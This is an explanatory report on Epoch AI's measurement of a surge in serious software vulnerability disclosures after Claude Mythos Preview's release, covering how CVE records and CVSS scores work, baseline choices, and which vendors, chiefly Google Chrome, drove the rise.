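# The rise in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos Preview, as measured by Epoch AI

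## What Epoch AI reported, and what a CVE is

In June 2026 a group of 21 large technology vendors and open-source projects disclosed around 1,500 serious security flaws in their products. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before 7 April 2026, the day on which the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find software flaws on its own. The count comes from Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), which appeared on 2 July. (Epoch AI later revised the June figure; 1,500 is the number it first published.)

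Epoch AI is a research organisation that mostly measures AI. It maintains FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, and tracks the computing capacity of the largest data centres. In June 2026 it added a public tool that charts software vulnerabilities by month. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), introduced the tool on 12 June, when the chart already showed a sharp rise in serious flaws. The tool covers every organisation that reports vulnerabilities to the public register, but the headline figure covers only the 21 that Epoch AI classes as notable. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the documentation for the data, lists 17 vendors, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and four open-source projects: Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL.

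### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. A classic example is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies in the name without checking its length. If the name is 80 bytes long, the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. Often the program just crashes. But the adjacent memory may hold the address of the next instruction to run, and an attacker who chooses those 16 bytes carefully can replace it with a different address and take control of the program.

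The 80-byte name is an exploit, meaning input or code that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, here a line of code that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. It protects only machines that have it installed.

### Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Flaws of this sort can sit in widely used code for decades, because finding them has taken rare skill and a lot of time. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic reported that it had used Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for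 16 years, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach similar ability before long. It did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, but gave it first to defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were the technology vendors Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for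 running the model, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups and the Apache Software Foundation. Seven of the eleven launch partners are also among the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's headline count, so at least a third of those organisations had early access to the model.

OpenAI followed in May with Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) describes it as an initiative for finding vulnerabilities in a company's own code, writing patches and checking that the patches work. Daybreak runs on variants of the model GPT-5.5 and on Codex Security, an OpenAI tool for examining code. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* recounts a demonstration in which Codex Security split the scanning of a codebase among ten subagents.

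The events leading up to Epoch AI's report ran as follows:

- **Late March 2026:** Glasswing partners receive Mythos Preview.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces the model and the programme.
- **7 May:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and, by Epoch AI's dating, opens its own programme for trusted partners. It introduces the Daybreak name on 11 May.
- **2 July:** Epoch AI reports the June record.

Partners had access to the model before it was announced on 7 April, so the date is a slightly imprecise dividing line. Epoch AI notes that work with the model before the announcement may have increased the number of reports in the preceding month.

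### How the CVE system works

Epoch AI counts CVEs. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public, numbered record of one vulnerability. Peter Sheingold of MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme, told CyberScoop that the programme's underlying value is that people in separate organisations can be certain they mean the same flaw. The register opened with 321 records in 1999 and held more than 240,000 by October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. It grew by 7,815 records in June 2026, across all organisations and levels of severity.

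CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has sponsored the programme for decades. A board with members from industry and government approves the rules, and MITRE acts as secretariat. CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, write most of the records. These are organisations with permission to assign CVE numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. CyberScoop reported that there were 447 of them in 2025. Some are research groups or national response teams, but many are vendors whose scope is their own products.

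Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the best-fitting scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to number a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, passes the job to another CNA. The current rules date from August 2026, but these provisions already applied in June.

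All 21 notable organizations are CNAs, so they write the records Epoch AI counts, and they have considerable discretion in doing so. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that its product has a vulnerability, and a CNA that cannot decide after an honest effort should assign a CVE number anyway. A finished record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public source. It does not need a severity score or a date of discovery.

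### One record, field by field

Google published CVE-2026-10946, a buffer overflow in its Chrome browser, in the first week of June. The entries below come from the copy in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10946* (2026).

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2026-10946 | A year and a serial number |
| State | Published | The record is public and its CNA has not withdrawn it |
| Assigner | Chrome | The CNA that wrote the record |
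| Reserved | 4 June 2026 | The day the CNA set the number aside |
| Published | 4 June 2026 | The date that places the flaw in June's count |
| Updated | 5 June 2026 | The latest change to the record |
| Description | Heap buffer overflow in the Media component | A malicious web page could run an attacker's code inside Chrome's sandbox, if the user made certain gestures |
| Product and versions | Google Chrome before 149.0.7827.53 | Users of older versions need to update |
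| Problem type | Heap buffer overflow | The class of mistake |

The heap is the pool of memory a program draws on as it runs, so this is the same kind of error as the overlong name, but in a different part of memory. The sandbox is a walled-off environment that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker with only this flaw would still be confined to the sandbox.

None of these fields records the day the overflow was found, or whether a person or a model found it. The rules make crediting a finder optional. The reservation date doesn't show when a flaw was found either, since a CNA may wait to reserve a number until the announcement is ready. Google reserved and published this one on the same day. Mozilla reserved CVE-2026-12303, a Firefox flaw, on the afternoon of 15 June and published it before noon on the 16th, according to timestamps in the copy held by GCVE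 (2026), another vulnerability database.

### How a flaw gets its score

The description of the Chrome flaw ends with Google's own rating, "Chromium security severity: High". Epoch AI's count uses a different scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the severity bands for the current versions as Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above).

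Under version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions. Five are about the attack: whether the attacker can work over a network or must be nearby or at the machine, whether success depends on special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account with privileges, whether a user has to do something, and whether the damage reaches past the component that contains the flaw. The other three are about how badly the attack harms confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

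For CVE-2026-10946, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-10946* (2026) lists a score of 7.5 and the answers behind it. The attack works over a network and needs no privileges, but it is complex and needs the user's help. Its effects stay within the vulnerable component, where the harm is high on all three counts. FIRST's specification attaches a number to each answer, and high harm is worth 0.56:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.56)^3\right] \approx 5.87$$

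The second part multiplies the values for network access, high complexity, no privileges and required user action, in that order:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 1.62$$

The two add up to 7.49, and the formula rounds up to the next tenth, giving 7.5, or High.

Changing a single answer can move a flaw into a different severity rating. If the scorer had decided that the attack did no harm to availability, the flaw would have scored 6.8, which is Medium, and would not have counted towards a total of High and Critical CVEs. If the attack had been low in complexity and had not needed the user's help, the flaw would have scored 9.8, which is Critical. Google published another Chrome heap overflow on the same day, CVE-2026-10949, which might let an attacker break out of the sandbox. Tenable's *CVE-2026-10949* (2026) lists the same answers except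 that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which raises the score to 8.3.

The rules do not require a CVSS score, so some records are published without one, and a third party such as CISA may add it later. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) notes that some of the week's entries may not have a score yet. Epoch AI classifies such a record as having unknown severity and counts it as serious only if someone later scores it 7.0 or higher.

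A high score also doesn't predict that a flaw will be attacked. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, stresses that the base score covers only a flaw's fixed properties, and that judging risk also requires knowing how exposed a system is and who threatens it. For the Chrome flaw, for example, Exploit Intel lists no known exploitation and an EPSS score of 0.36%. EPSS is a separate system that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw within the next 30 days.

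### What a monthly count measures

Epoch AI sorts CVEs by publication date, so its June figure measures what the 21 organisations published in June. It does not measure how many flaws their products contain or when anyone found them.

The gap between discovery and publication can be long. Once a CNA makes a CVE number public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The CVE Program does not limit how long a vendor can keep a flaw secret before then, so vendors set their own policies, and they commonly keep a flaw secret while they build the fix. The OpenBSD flaw had been in the code for 27 years when Mythos Preview found it, but a CVE for it would count in the month somebody published the record. A month with many CVEs may therefore reflect many new discoveries, or fixes for flaws that vendors had known about since the spring.

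The count excludes flaws that someone has found but not disclosed, including many of the more than 10,000 serious ones that Anthropic credits to Project Glasswing.

Even as a count of published flaws, the figure is approximate. CNAs are supposed to give a separate number to each flaw that a developer could fix independently, but they do not always do so. In GCVE's copy, one Firefox record from June covers a batch of memory bugs under a single number. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September show that the board discussed this practice and then began working to change the relevant rules from "should" to "must".

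## How the 3.5 times figure was calculated

The 3.5 figure is June's count of High and Critical CVEs divided by the pre-Mythos record, the most that the 21 notable organizations had published in any one month before 7 April. Both counts depend on which records and organizations are included and whose severity scores are used. Some of these choices barely affect the ratio, but one more than halves it.

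### Reading the register by month

Epoch AI uses cvelistV5, the CVE Program's repository of machine-readable records. It processes every record published since the start of 2020 and groups them by the month they were published, rather than when the flaw was discovered. The headline count depends only on which CNA wrote each record, when it was published and how severe the flaw is.

A month is about the shortest usable unit. *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, an analysis of CVE publication by the security data company Empirical Security, also uses monthly counts, because events like Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday, when the company releases most of its fixes, make finer patterns hard to read. Even monthly totals are uneven. Oracle, one of the 21, publishes on a schedule that Empirical Security describes as closer to quarterly, or "somewhat random". A month that includes an Oracle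 batch will have a higher count even if no one found more flaws.

### Who counts as notable

Epoch AI classes a CNA as notable if it makes widely deployed software or hardware, or is a major open-source project or foundation. The CNA must also have published at least 50 CVEs since 2020, to show that it runs an active CVE programme. Seventeen vendors and four open-source projects qualify. The vendors are Adobe, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Apple, Cisco, GitHub, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Qualcomm, Red Hat, Samsung, SAP and VMware (owned by Broadcom). The open-source projects are Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. GitHub also writes CVE records for projects that it hosts, but Epoch AI counts it only for flaws in its own products. All other CNAs are grouped as "Other".

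The count assigns each vulnerability to the CNA that wrote its record. If another CNA writes the record for a flaw in a Cisco router, the flaw is counted under "Other" rather than Cisco.

Epoch AI's documentation says it singled out a group to keep the data manageable, and its August update adds that it wanted to avoid "noisy submissions from less reputable sources". Applying the 50-record threshold requires no judgement, but deciding what counts as "widely deployed" or "major" does. Epoch AI does not explain why it included or omitted particular organisations. For example, the list omits Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor and a launch partner of Project Glasswing.

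The list of 21 organisations could not have been chosen to produce June's result, because Epoch AI already mentioned them in the newsletter introducing its tool on 12 June, before the month was half over. Its staff had by then seen the figures for April and May, which were already high, so those figures could have influenced the choice in a way that would have been impossible if the list had been fixed before the rise began. But the selection rule doesn't involve growth, and most of the names would be on anybody's list of large technology companies.

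Linux affects the counts for earlier months more than the count for June. It became a CNA in February 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, then began assigning CVEs for thousands of backported bug fixes, which are repairs copied from the newest version of the software into older versions still in use. That made the counts for 2024 and 2025 unusually high. June is compared with a period that includes those years, so any of these Linux records that received a High score would raise the comparison figure and make the multiple smaller.

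### Which severity score wins

A CVE record can hold several CVSS scores, from different scorers and under different versions of the system. Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score if there is one, and otherwise a score from an Authorized Data Publisher (ADP), a third party such as CISA. Where scores exist under several versions of CVSS, Epoch AI prefers version 4.0, then 3.1, then 3.0. It classifies a record with none of these scores as "Unknown" and leaves it out of the serious count.

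Suppose a vendor scores its own flaw at 6.8 and CISA scores it at 7.5. The vendor's score is used, so the flaw counts as Medium. If the vendor had given no score, the flaw would count as High. If the vendor gives 7.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0, the flaw also counts as Medium. So if a vendor started scoring its flaws higher, its count of serious flaws would rise even if it had no more CVEs.

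Missing severity scores are a bigger problem in the older data. In Epoch AI's table for all CNAs, severity is unknown for 1,140 of the 1,513 CVEs from June 2020 (75%), compared with 61% in June 2022 and 3.5% in June 2026. Some early months must therefore have had more High or Critical CVEs than the table shows, but no month before 2024 could have matched the 4,125 across all CNAs in June 2026. Even if every unscored CVE from before 2024 were High or Critical, the highest monthly total in that period would be 1,786, in August 2022.

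### Two figures for June

In July, Epoch AI put June's count at around 1,500 and the multiple at more than 3.5. In August, it raised the count to around 1,550 and lowered the multiple to "more than 3×". It also revised its figure for the pre-Mythos record from roughly 440 to roughly 490.

| Version | June count | Pre-Mythos record | Stated multiple | Multiple from the rounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
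| July | around 1,500 | roughly 440 | more than 3.5 | 3.4 |
| August update | around 1,550 | roughly 490 | more than 3 | 3.2 |

The 3.5 times figure compares June with the highest month before Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, in reporting the July figures, slightly misstates this as a multiple of "the previous monthly record". By June, the previous record was May's, and June's count was far less than 3.5 times that.

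Dividing 1,500 by 440 gives 3.41, which is below 3.5, but rounding could explain the difference. If Epoch AI rounded June's count to the nearest hundred and the record to the nearest ten, June's count could be anything from 1,450 to 1,549 and the record anything from 435 to 444. The multiple could then be anything from 3.27 to 3.56. It would exceed 3.5 only if June's count were at least 1,523, near the top of its range. That may well be what happened, but the rounded figures aren't precise enough to confirm it.

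Rounding affects the multiple less in the August figures. If Epoch AI rounded June's count to the nearest 50 and the record to the nearest ten, the multiple is between about 3.1 and 3.2, which is below 3.5. Both counts had risen by about 50 since July, an increase of 3% for June but 11% for the record, so the multiple shrank. A reader who wants one number can use "a little over 3".

Epoch AI attributes the changes to CVEs that were scored or amended after publication, and says its figures for 2025 went up. For example, if CISA gives a score of 7.5 to an unscored CVE from a year ago, the serious count for that earlier month rises by one. Epoch AI does not name the CVEs that changed. The size of the revision, an extra 50 serious CVEs in the record month of a group of 21, is a bit surprising because counts for old months usually change little. Between the versions of the table for all CNAs that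 Epoch AI published on 21 November and 5 December, June's entries did not change, and no earlier month changed by more than one or two CVEs.

### The same comparison for every CNA

The choice of organisations affects the figure more than anything discussed so far. The 5 December version of Epoch AI's table covers all CNAs, so the calculation can be run on the whole register.

| Month | Critical | High | Critical and High | All severities | June 2026 (Critical and High) as a multiple |
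|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 401 | 1,890 | 2,291 | 4,991 | 1.8 |
| Average month of 2025 | 332 | 1,302 | 1,634 | 3,983 | 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 621 | 2,305 | 2,926 | 5,923 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 557 | 2,004 | 2,561 | 5,649 | 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 673 | 2,574 | 3,247 | 6,824 | 1.3 |
| June 2026 | 928 | 3,197 | 4,125 | 7,815 | 1.0 |

June's 4,125 serious CVEs were 1.4 times the 2,926 in March 2026, the highest month before the announcement. March is an imperfect baseline because Glasswing partners already had the model by the end of that month. June's total was 1.8 times the 2,291 in May 2024, the highest month before 2026. By either comparison, the rise is real but much smaller than for the 21.

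Severity scoring explains little of the rise. Disclosures of all severities rose by a factor of 1.3 from March to June, close to the factor of 1.4 for serious flaws alone. Counting all 273 unscored CVEs from June as serious would raise the factor for serious flaws only from 1.4 to 1.5.

How can 21 organisations show a multiple of 3.2 inside a register that shows 1.4? The growth of a whole is an average of the growth of its parts, with each part weighted by its share of the earlier count. If the chosen group had a share $w$ of that count and grew by a factor $g$, and everyone else grew by a factor $h$, then the whole grew by

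$$R = w\,g + (1 - w)\,h$$

The notable organizations' record was roughly 490, so they cannot have published more than that in March 2026, when the whole register had 2,926 serious CVEs. Their share was at most 17%. In June they published around 1,550 of 4,125, or 38%. That leaves at least 2,436 for all other CNAs in March and about 2,575 in June, an increase of no more than 6%. Putting the numbers in gives

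$$R \approx 0.17 \times 3.2 + 0.83 \times 1.06 \approx 1.4$$

The 6% is rough, because it combines an August figure for the 21 with a December figure for the register. Still, June had 1,199 more serious CVEs than March, and the 21 organisations in the headline group accounted for at least 1,060 (88%) of that increase.

Growth at other CNAs looks larger if the comparison starts a month earlier, in February. The number of serious vulnerabilities in the register rose from 1,905 in February to 2,926 in March. The 21 organisations published at most 490 in March, so more than half of the increase came from other CNAs. The count from other CNAs may have grown by as much as 80% between February and June, but most of that growth came before the announcement, whereas the 21 organisations' growth came after it.

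Growth could concentrate in a group like this for ordinary reasons. At least seven of the 21 had early access to Mythos Preview. Publishing a CVE also requires staff. Empirical Security stresses that staff argue over whether a report describes a real vulnerability, and that each CNA has limited time and decides which reports to handle first. A company the size of Microsoft can presumably publish its findings faster than a CNA with two employees.

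Empirical Security is also the sharpest critic of this kind of count. It examined the 100 most prolific CNAs one at a time and found that only 24 had measurably sped up their publishing in the last 18 months, while others had held steady or slowed down. Among the 16 largest, those whose publishing rose sharply included Patchstack, Wordfence, VulnDB and VulnCheck, none of which is among Epoch AI's 21. VulnDB and VulnCheck had been accelerating since they began publishing, which Empirical Security takes as a sign that they were building up their own capacity rather than reacting to a surge of AI reports. In a footnote, it contrasts its method with that of others who "selectively picked a set of CNAs, aggregated them," and then announced a spike, a description that fits Epoch AI, though the footnote doesn't name it.

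The complaint is partly right. A total for 21 organisations can hide the fact that a few of them produced most of the rise. The 3.5 times figure also doesn't measure growth in the register as a whole, so it is wrong to read the headline as "serious vulnerabilities have more than tripled". But the group was chosen by a stated rule about size and importance, and large vendors are a sensible place to look first for the model's effect because they got access first. A total for all CNAs would also be distorted, because it would include hundreds of organisations that had no access to the model, diluting any change at those that did.

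### A second count, by Dror Poleg

A separate tally also shows a large rise, which is some evidence that the increase doesn't come from how Epoch AI processed its data. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, the writer Dror Poleg counted 2,363 CVEs rated Critical or High from 20 vendors in July 2026, about 5.5 times the 433 in July 2025. Critical CVEs rose from 63 to 703, about 11 times as many, and High ones rose from 370 to 1,660, about 4.5 times as many.

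Poleg's 20 vendors are Epoch AI's 21 without Amazon Web Services, which has no entry of its own in the list of CNAs he used. He gets the records from NVD, the US government's database, and identifies each vendor by its CNA code. He accepts only severity scores recorded by the vendor itself, whereas Epoch AI also accepts CISA's score when the vendor gave none.

Both differences should make his total lower than Epoch AI's, which was around 2,500 for the same month, about 6% higher than his. That gap is small compared with a fivefold rise, but it doesn't measure exactly how much Amazon and the third-party scores add, because the two totals may come from different days.

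He also left out the scores that NVD's own analysts assign. NVD can rate only a limited number of records a month. Poleg found in *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* that it had rated over 90% of new CVEs in early 2024 but only about an eighth by mid-2026. About half of the records it did rate were High or Critical throughout. A chart of those ratings would therefore have shown no surge, however many serious flaws vendors reported, and anyone using them to check Epoch AI's result could easily conclude, wrongly, that there had been no rise.

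This second count is less independent than it looks. NVD republishes the CVE Program's records, so both counts use the same entries, and they have 20 organisations in common. The rise still appears in Poleg's count, which obtains the records by a different route and applies a stricter severity rule, but this doesn't show whether other vendors would have given a similar result. The whole register again shows a smaller rise. Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* gives 9,919 CVEs of all severities in July 2026 against 3,933 a year earlier, a factor of 2.5, which is less than half the increase in serious CVEs from his 20 vendors.

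Unlike Epoch AI's approach, comparing July with July largely cancels out the effect of quarterly publishing, because a vendor's batch that falls in July this year probably fell in July last year too. Poleg also observes that his counts began climbing in February and March, before Anthropic's announcement. That early climb evidently did not set a record for the 21 organisations, since Epoch AI attributes the change in the pre-Mythos record to its revised figures for 2025.

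### A record month or an average one

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from 11 June, three weeks before the headline finding, used a different baseline. It reported that serious CVEs from the same 21 organisations exceeded "the 2025 baseline" by 142% in April and 262% in May. That baseline is presumably the monthly average for 2025.

An excess of 142% means 2.4 times the baseline, and 262% means 3.6 times. The 3.6 for May can't be compared directly with the 3.5 for June in the July headline, because the May figure is relative to a typical month and the June figure is relative to the busiest one. The Decoder describes June as a new peak in Epoch AI's chart, so June's count was higher than May's and must have been more than 3.6 times the 2025 baseline.

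The table for all CNAs shows how much the choice of baseline changes the multiple. June 2026 had 2.5 times as many serious CVEs as the average month of 2025, which had 1,634, but only 1.4 times as many as the earlier record month, March 2026.

Comparing a month with the previous record is a stricter test than comparing it with an average. A count three times the highest of 75 earlier months is very unlikely to be ordinary variation, whereas a count above the average happens about half the time. December 2025, months before the announcement, had 1.4 times that year's average across all CNAs. The weakness of a record is that it depends on a single month. If Oracle's batch and a large Microsoft release happened to fall in the same month, that month would become the baseline. Rescoring 50 old flaws from the record month, as seems to have happened over the summer, lowers the multiple from 3.4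 to 3.2. By comparison, 50 extra CVEs in one month would raise a twelve-month average by only about four.

June exceeded the previous record by a wide margin even after the revision, and that record is the better baseline for judging whether the month was unusual. The average is more useful for estimating how much more there was to patch than in a normal month of 2025, and Epoch AI's headline understates that increase.

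## Which vendors produced the rise, and how each one counts

Disclosed vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser grew faster than those in any other large product in the first half of 2026, and Chrome was probably the biggest single source of June's record. Even if every Chrome flaw fixed in June had counted as serious, the rest of the 21 notable organizations' serious flaws that month would still have outnumbered those the whole group had published in any month before 7 April. Vendor figures are hard to compare, though, because vendors disagree about which flaws deserve a CVE, and Google seems to have changed its own practice a few months before the rise.

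### Growth and size

Epoch AI's written reports give only a total for the group, so the vendor figures here come from other counts. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), a May analysis for the security company VulnCheck, compared the year so far with 2025. Chrome had 6.6 times as many CVEs (up 563%), and VMware, Apache and Mozilla each had between 2.6 and 2.8 times as many. These figures cover all severities, and roughly three quarters of the period falls before 7 April.

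Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer who posts as gregkh (2026), counted the CVEs each vendor published from January to June, again at all severities. Unlike growth rates, these counts show how much each vendor added to the total.

| Vendor or product | Growth by May 2026 (Garrity) | CVEs, January to June 2026 (gregkh) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | not given | 2,308 |
| Google Chrome | +563% | 1,584 |
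| Microsoft | not given | 843 |
| Oracle | not given | 445 |
| Adobe | not given | 395 |
| Red Hat | not given | 340 |
| Apache | +170% | 310 |
| Apple | not given | 284 |
| Mozilla | +157% | 255 (Firefox only) |
| VMware | +181% | fewer than 284 |

CVE counts for Apache and VMware nearly tripled, but from a small base. Chrome had five times as many CVEs as Apache, and its count was growing more than twice as fast.

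Neither count shows which of the 21 organisations stayed flat, because Kroah-Hartman gives no figures for earlier years and Garrity mostly reports the large increases. But thirteen of the 21, including Cisco, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, aren't among Kroah-Hartman's ten largest vendors, so each published fewer than 284 CVEs in six months (about 47 a month), not counting any among the 1,308 records that name no vendor. Even if their counts rose, none of them is likely to have changed the group's total much by itself.

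Garrity reports a 476% increase at GitHub, nearly as steep as Chrome's, but it covers the many open-source projects for which GitHub writes vulnerability records. GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli told him that no project accounted for more than about 7% of the volume and no reporter for more than about 3%. For GitHub, Epoch AI counts only flaws in the company's own products, so the headline figure excludes nearly all of this growth.

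### Chrome

Chrome's security advisories name the finder of each flaw they list. In late March and early April, they credited Google with only a handful. The number rose to 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. The May advisory was for Chrome 148, which had 127 fixes according to heise's *Google Chrome*, so Google found about four in five of the flaws itself.

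Chrome 149 came out in early June with fixes for 429 vulnerabilities, a record for one release. According to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* (2026), outside researchers reported 3 of the 22 flaws that Google rated critical, 10 of about 90 that it rated high, and about 40 of the roughly 300 that it rated lower. Google found the rest, nearly 90% of the total.

Chrome 150 followed on 30 June. The Chrome Security team reports 1,072 fixes in these two milestones (numbered major versions) in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). That is more than in the previous 23 milestones combined, so the average rose from fewer than 47 fixes per milestone to 536.

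The team had used language models since 2023, at first to improve fuzzing, which tests a program automatically by feeding it large amounts of unusual input. In 2025 it worked with Google DeepMind on Big Sleep, an AI agent that found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. In early 2026 it built an agent harness, software that gives a model a task and tools, and used Google's Gemini models to search the wider Chrome codebase. One flaw it found was more than 13 years old. An attacker who had already taken over the process that draws web pages could use the flaw to make the browser read files on the user's computer.

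The team then improved the harness, which can now run models from different developers and has access to a knowledge base of Chrome's earlier CVEs and full code change history. Developers write files explaining which parts of the code should trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent reads them. The team also scans the same code more than once, because a model may find something on a second run that it missed on the first.

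A Chrome flaw doesn't add to the CVE count until Google ships the fix. According to Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, a member of the security team assigns the CVE number when the fix reaches Stable, the version most people use. A better search tool alone could therefore have produced just a long backlog, but Google also automated the later steps. Sorting a single report used to take someone 5 to 30 minutes or more. Software now filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw, estimates its severity and assigns it to a developer. Other agents write several possible fixes, choose between them and write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Chrome's CVE count therefore reflects how fast Google can fix flaws as well as how fast it can find them.

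They also leave out flaws that Google catches before release. In May alone, its automated checks stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, and these never became CVEs.

Outside researchers were sending in more reports too. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports than in the whole of 2025. In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, a message to developers on 17 April, Bawa (2026) attributed the increase in security bugs to AI models becoming better at finding them. Google also had access to Mythos Preview and did not answer SecurityWeek's questions about how many of the Chrome flaws each model had found.

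### Whether Google used to number its own finds

There is good evidence that Google once left at least some of its own discoveries out of the CVE register and later began including them. This change would make Chrome's growth look too large.

Chromium's *Security Release Management*, an older policy page, says that every flaw reported from outside will get a CVE. It also says that the release notes have focused on those reports since Chrome 27, partly because this "saves the precious resource of CVEs". The notes for Chrome 141, which Google (2025) released in September, fit that policy fairly well. They count 21 security fixes but list only 12 CVEs, two of them for flaws found by Big Sleep. A single line covers "various fixes from internal audits, fuzzing and other initiatives".

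By January the notes had changed. Mondoo's copy, *CHROME-2026-01-13* (2026), lists ten fixes and ten CVEs for Chrome 144, including two CVEs marked "Reported by Google". Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from mid-June, still introduces its list as highlighting the work of external researchers, but the first entry is a critical flaw that Google found. In July the Chrome team said it was standard practice to publicly disclose every security bug that reaches Stable, whoever found it.

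Google does not appear to have announced a change, but a few release notes suggest that its practice changed between September 2025 and January 2026, before Mythos Preview was publicly known.

If Google had assigned a CVE to each of the 21 fixes in Chrome 141, that release would have had 1.75 times as many CVEs. Applying the same correction to all of Chrome's 2025 figures would reduce its growth from 6.6 times to about 3.8 times. This correction is based on only one release, but the effect could clearly be large for Chrome.

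It is much smaller for the headline figure, because Chrome had relatively few flaws to leave out. Before Chrome 149, the average milestone had fewer than 47 fixes. Even if Google had given none of them CVE numbers and all would have scored High or Critical, adding 47 to the pre-Mythos record of roughly 490 would lower June's multiple from 3.2 to about 2.9, using Epoch AI's August figures. The jump from fewer than 47 fixes per milestone to 536 doesn't depend on CVE numbers, since Google was counting fixes.

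### Google's labels and CVSS scores

Google's own severity labels, which run from Low to Critical, can differ a lot from the CVSS scores that Epoch AI uses.

CVE-2026-9126, published on 20 May, is a use-after-free flaw, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it. A malicious web page could use the flaw to run code inside Chrome's sandbox. Google rated its severity Medium. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9126* (2026) shows that the record first appeared without a CVSS score and received one of 8.8 after 45 minutes. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-9126 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) lists the score's source as an identifier that belongs to CISA.

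The score follows from CISA's answers. The attack works over a network, is low in complexity, needs no privileges and requires the user to do something, such as open a page. It stays within the vulnerable component but does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact part of the formula is therefore 5.87, as for the Chrome overflow scored earlier. Low complexity is worth 0.77, where high complexity is worth 0.44, so the other part is larger:

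$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 2.84$$

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. Google gave no CVSS score, so Epoch AI uses CISA's, and this Medium flaw counts as High.

A June record shows the same division of labour. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-12462* (2026), the part written by Google contains no CVSS score, and the part written by CISA supplies a 7.5. The disagreement can also run the other way. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9991* (2026) describes a flaw that Google rated High, but its CVSS score is only 3.1. Adding one more June flaw, from Averlon's *CVE-2026-11207*, and two that heise reported from Chrome 148 gives a sense of the spread:

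| CVE | Google's label | CVSS score | CVSS band | Serious in Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-11207 | Medium | 9.6 | Critical | Yes |
| CVE-2026-9126 | Medium | 8.8 | High | Yes |
| CVE-2026-7896 | Critical | 8.8 | High | Yes |
| CVE-2026-7897 | Critical | 7.5 | High | Yes |
| CVE-2026-12462 | High | 7.5 | High | Yes |
| CVE-2026-9991 | High | 3.1 | Low | No |

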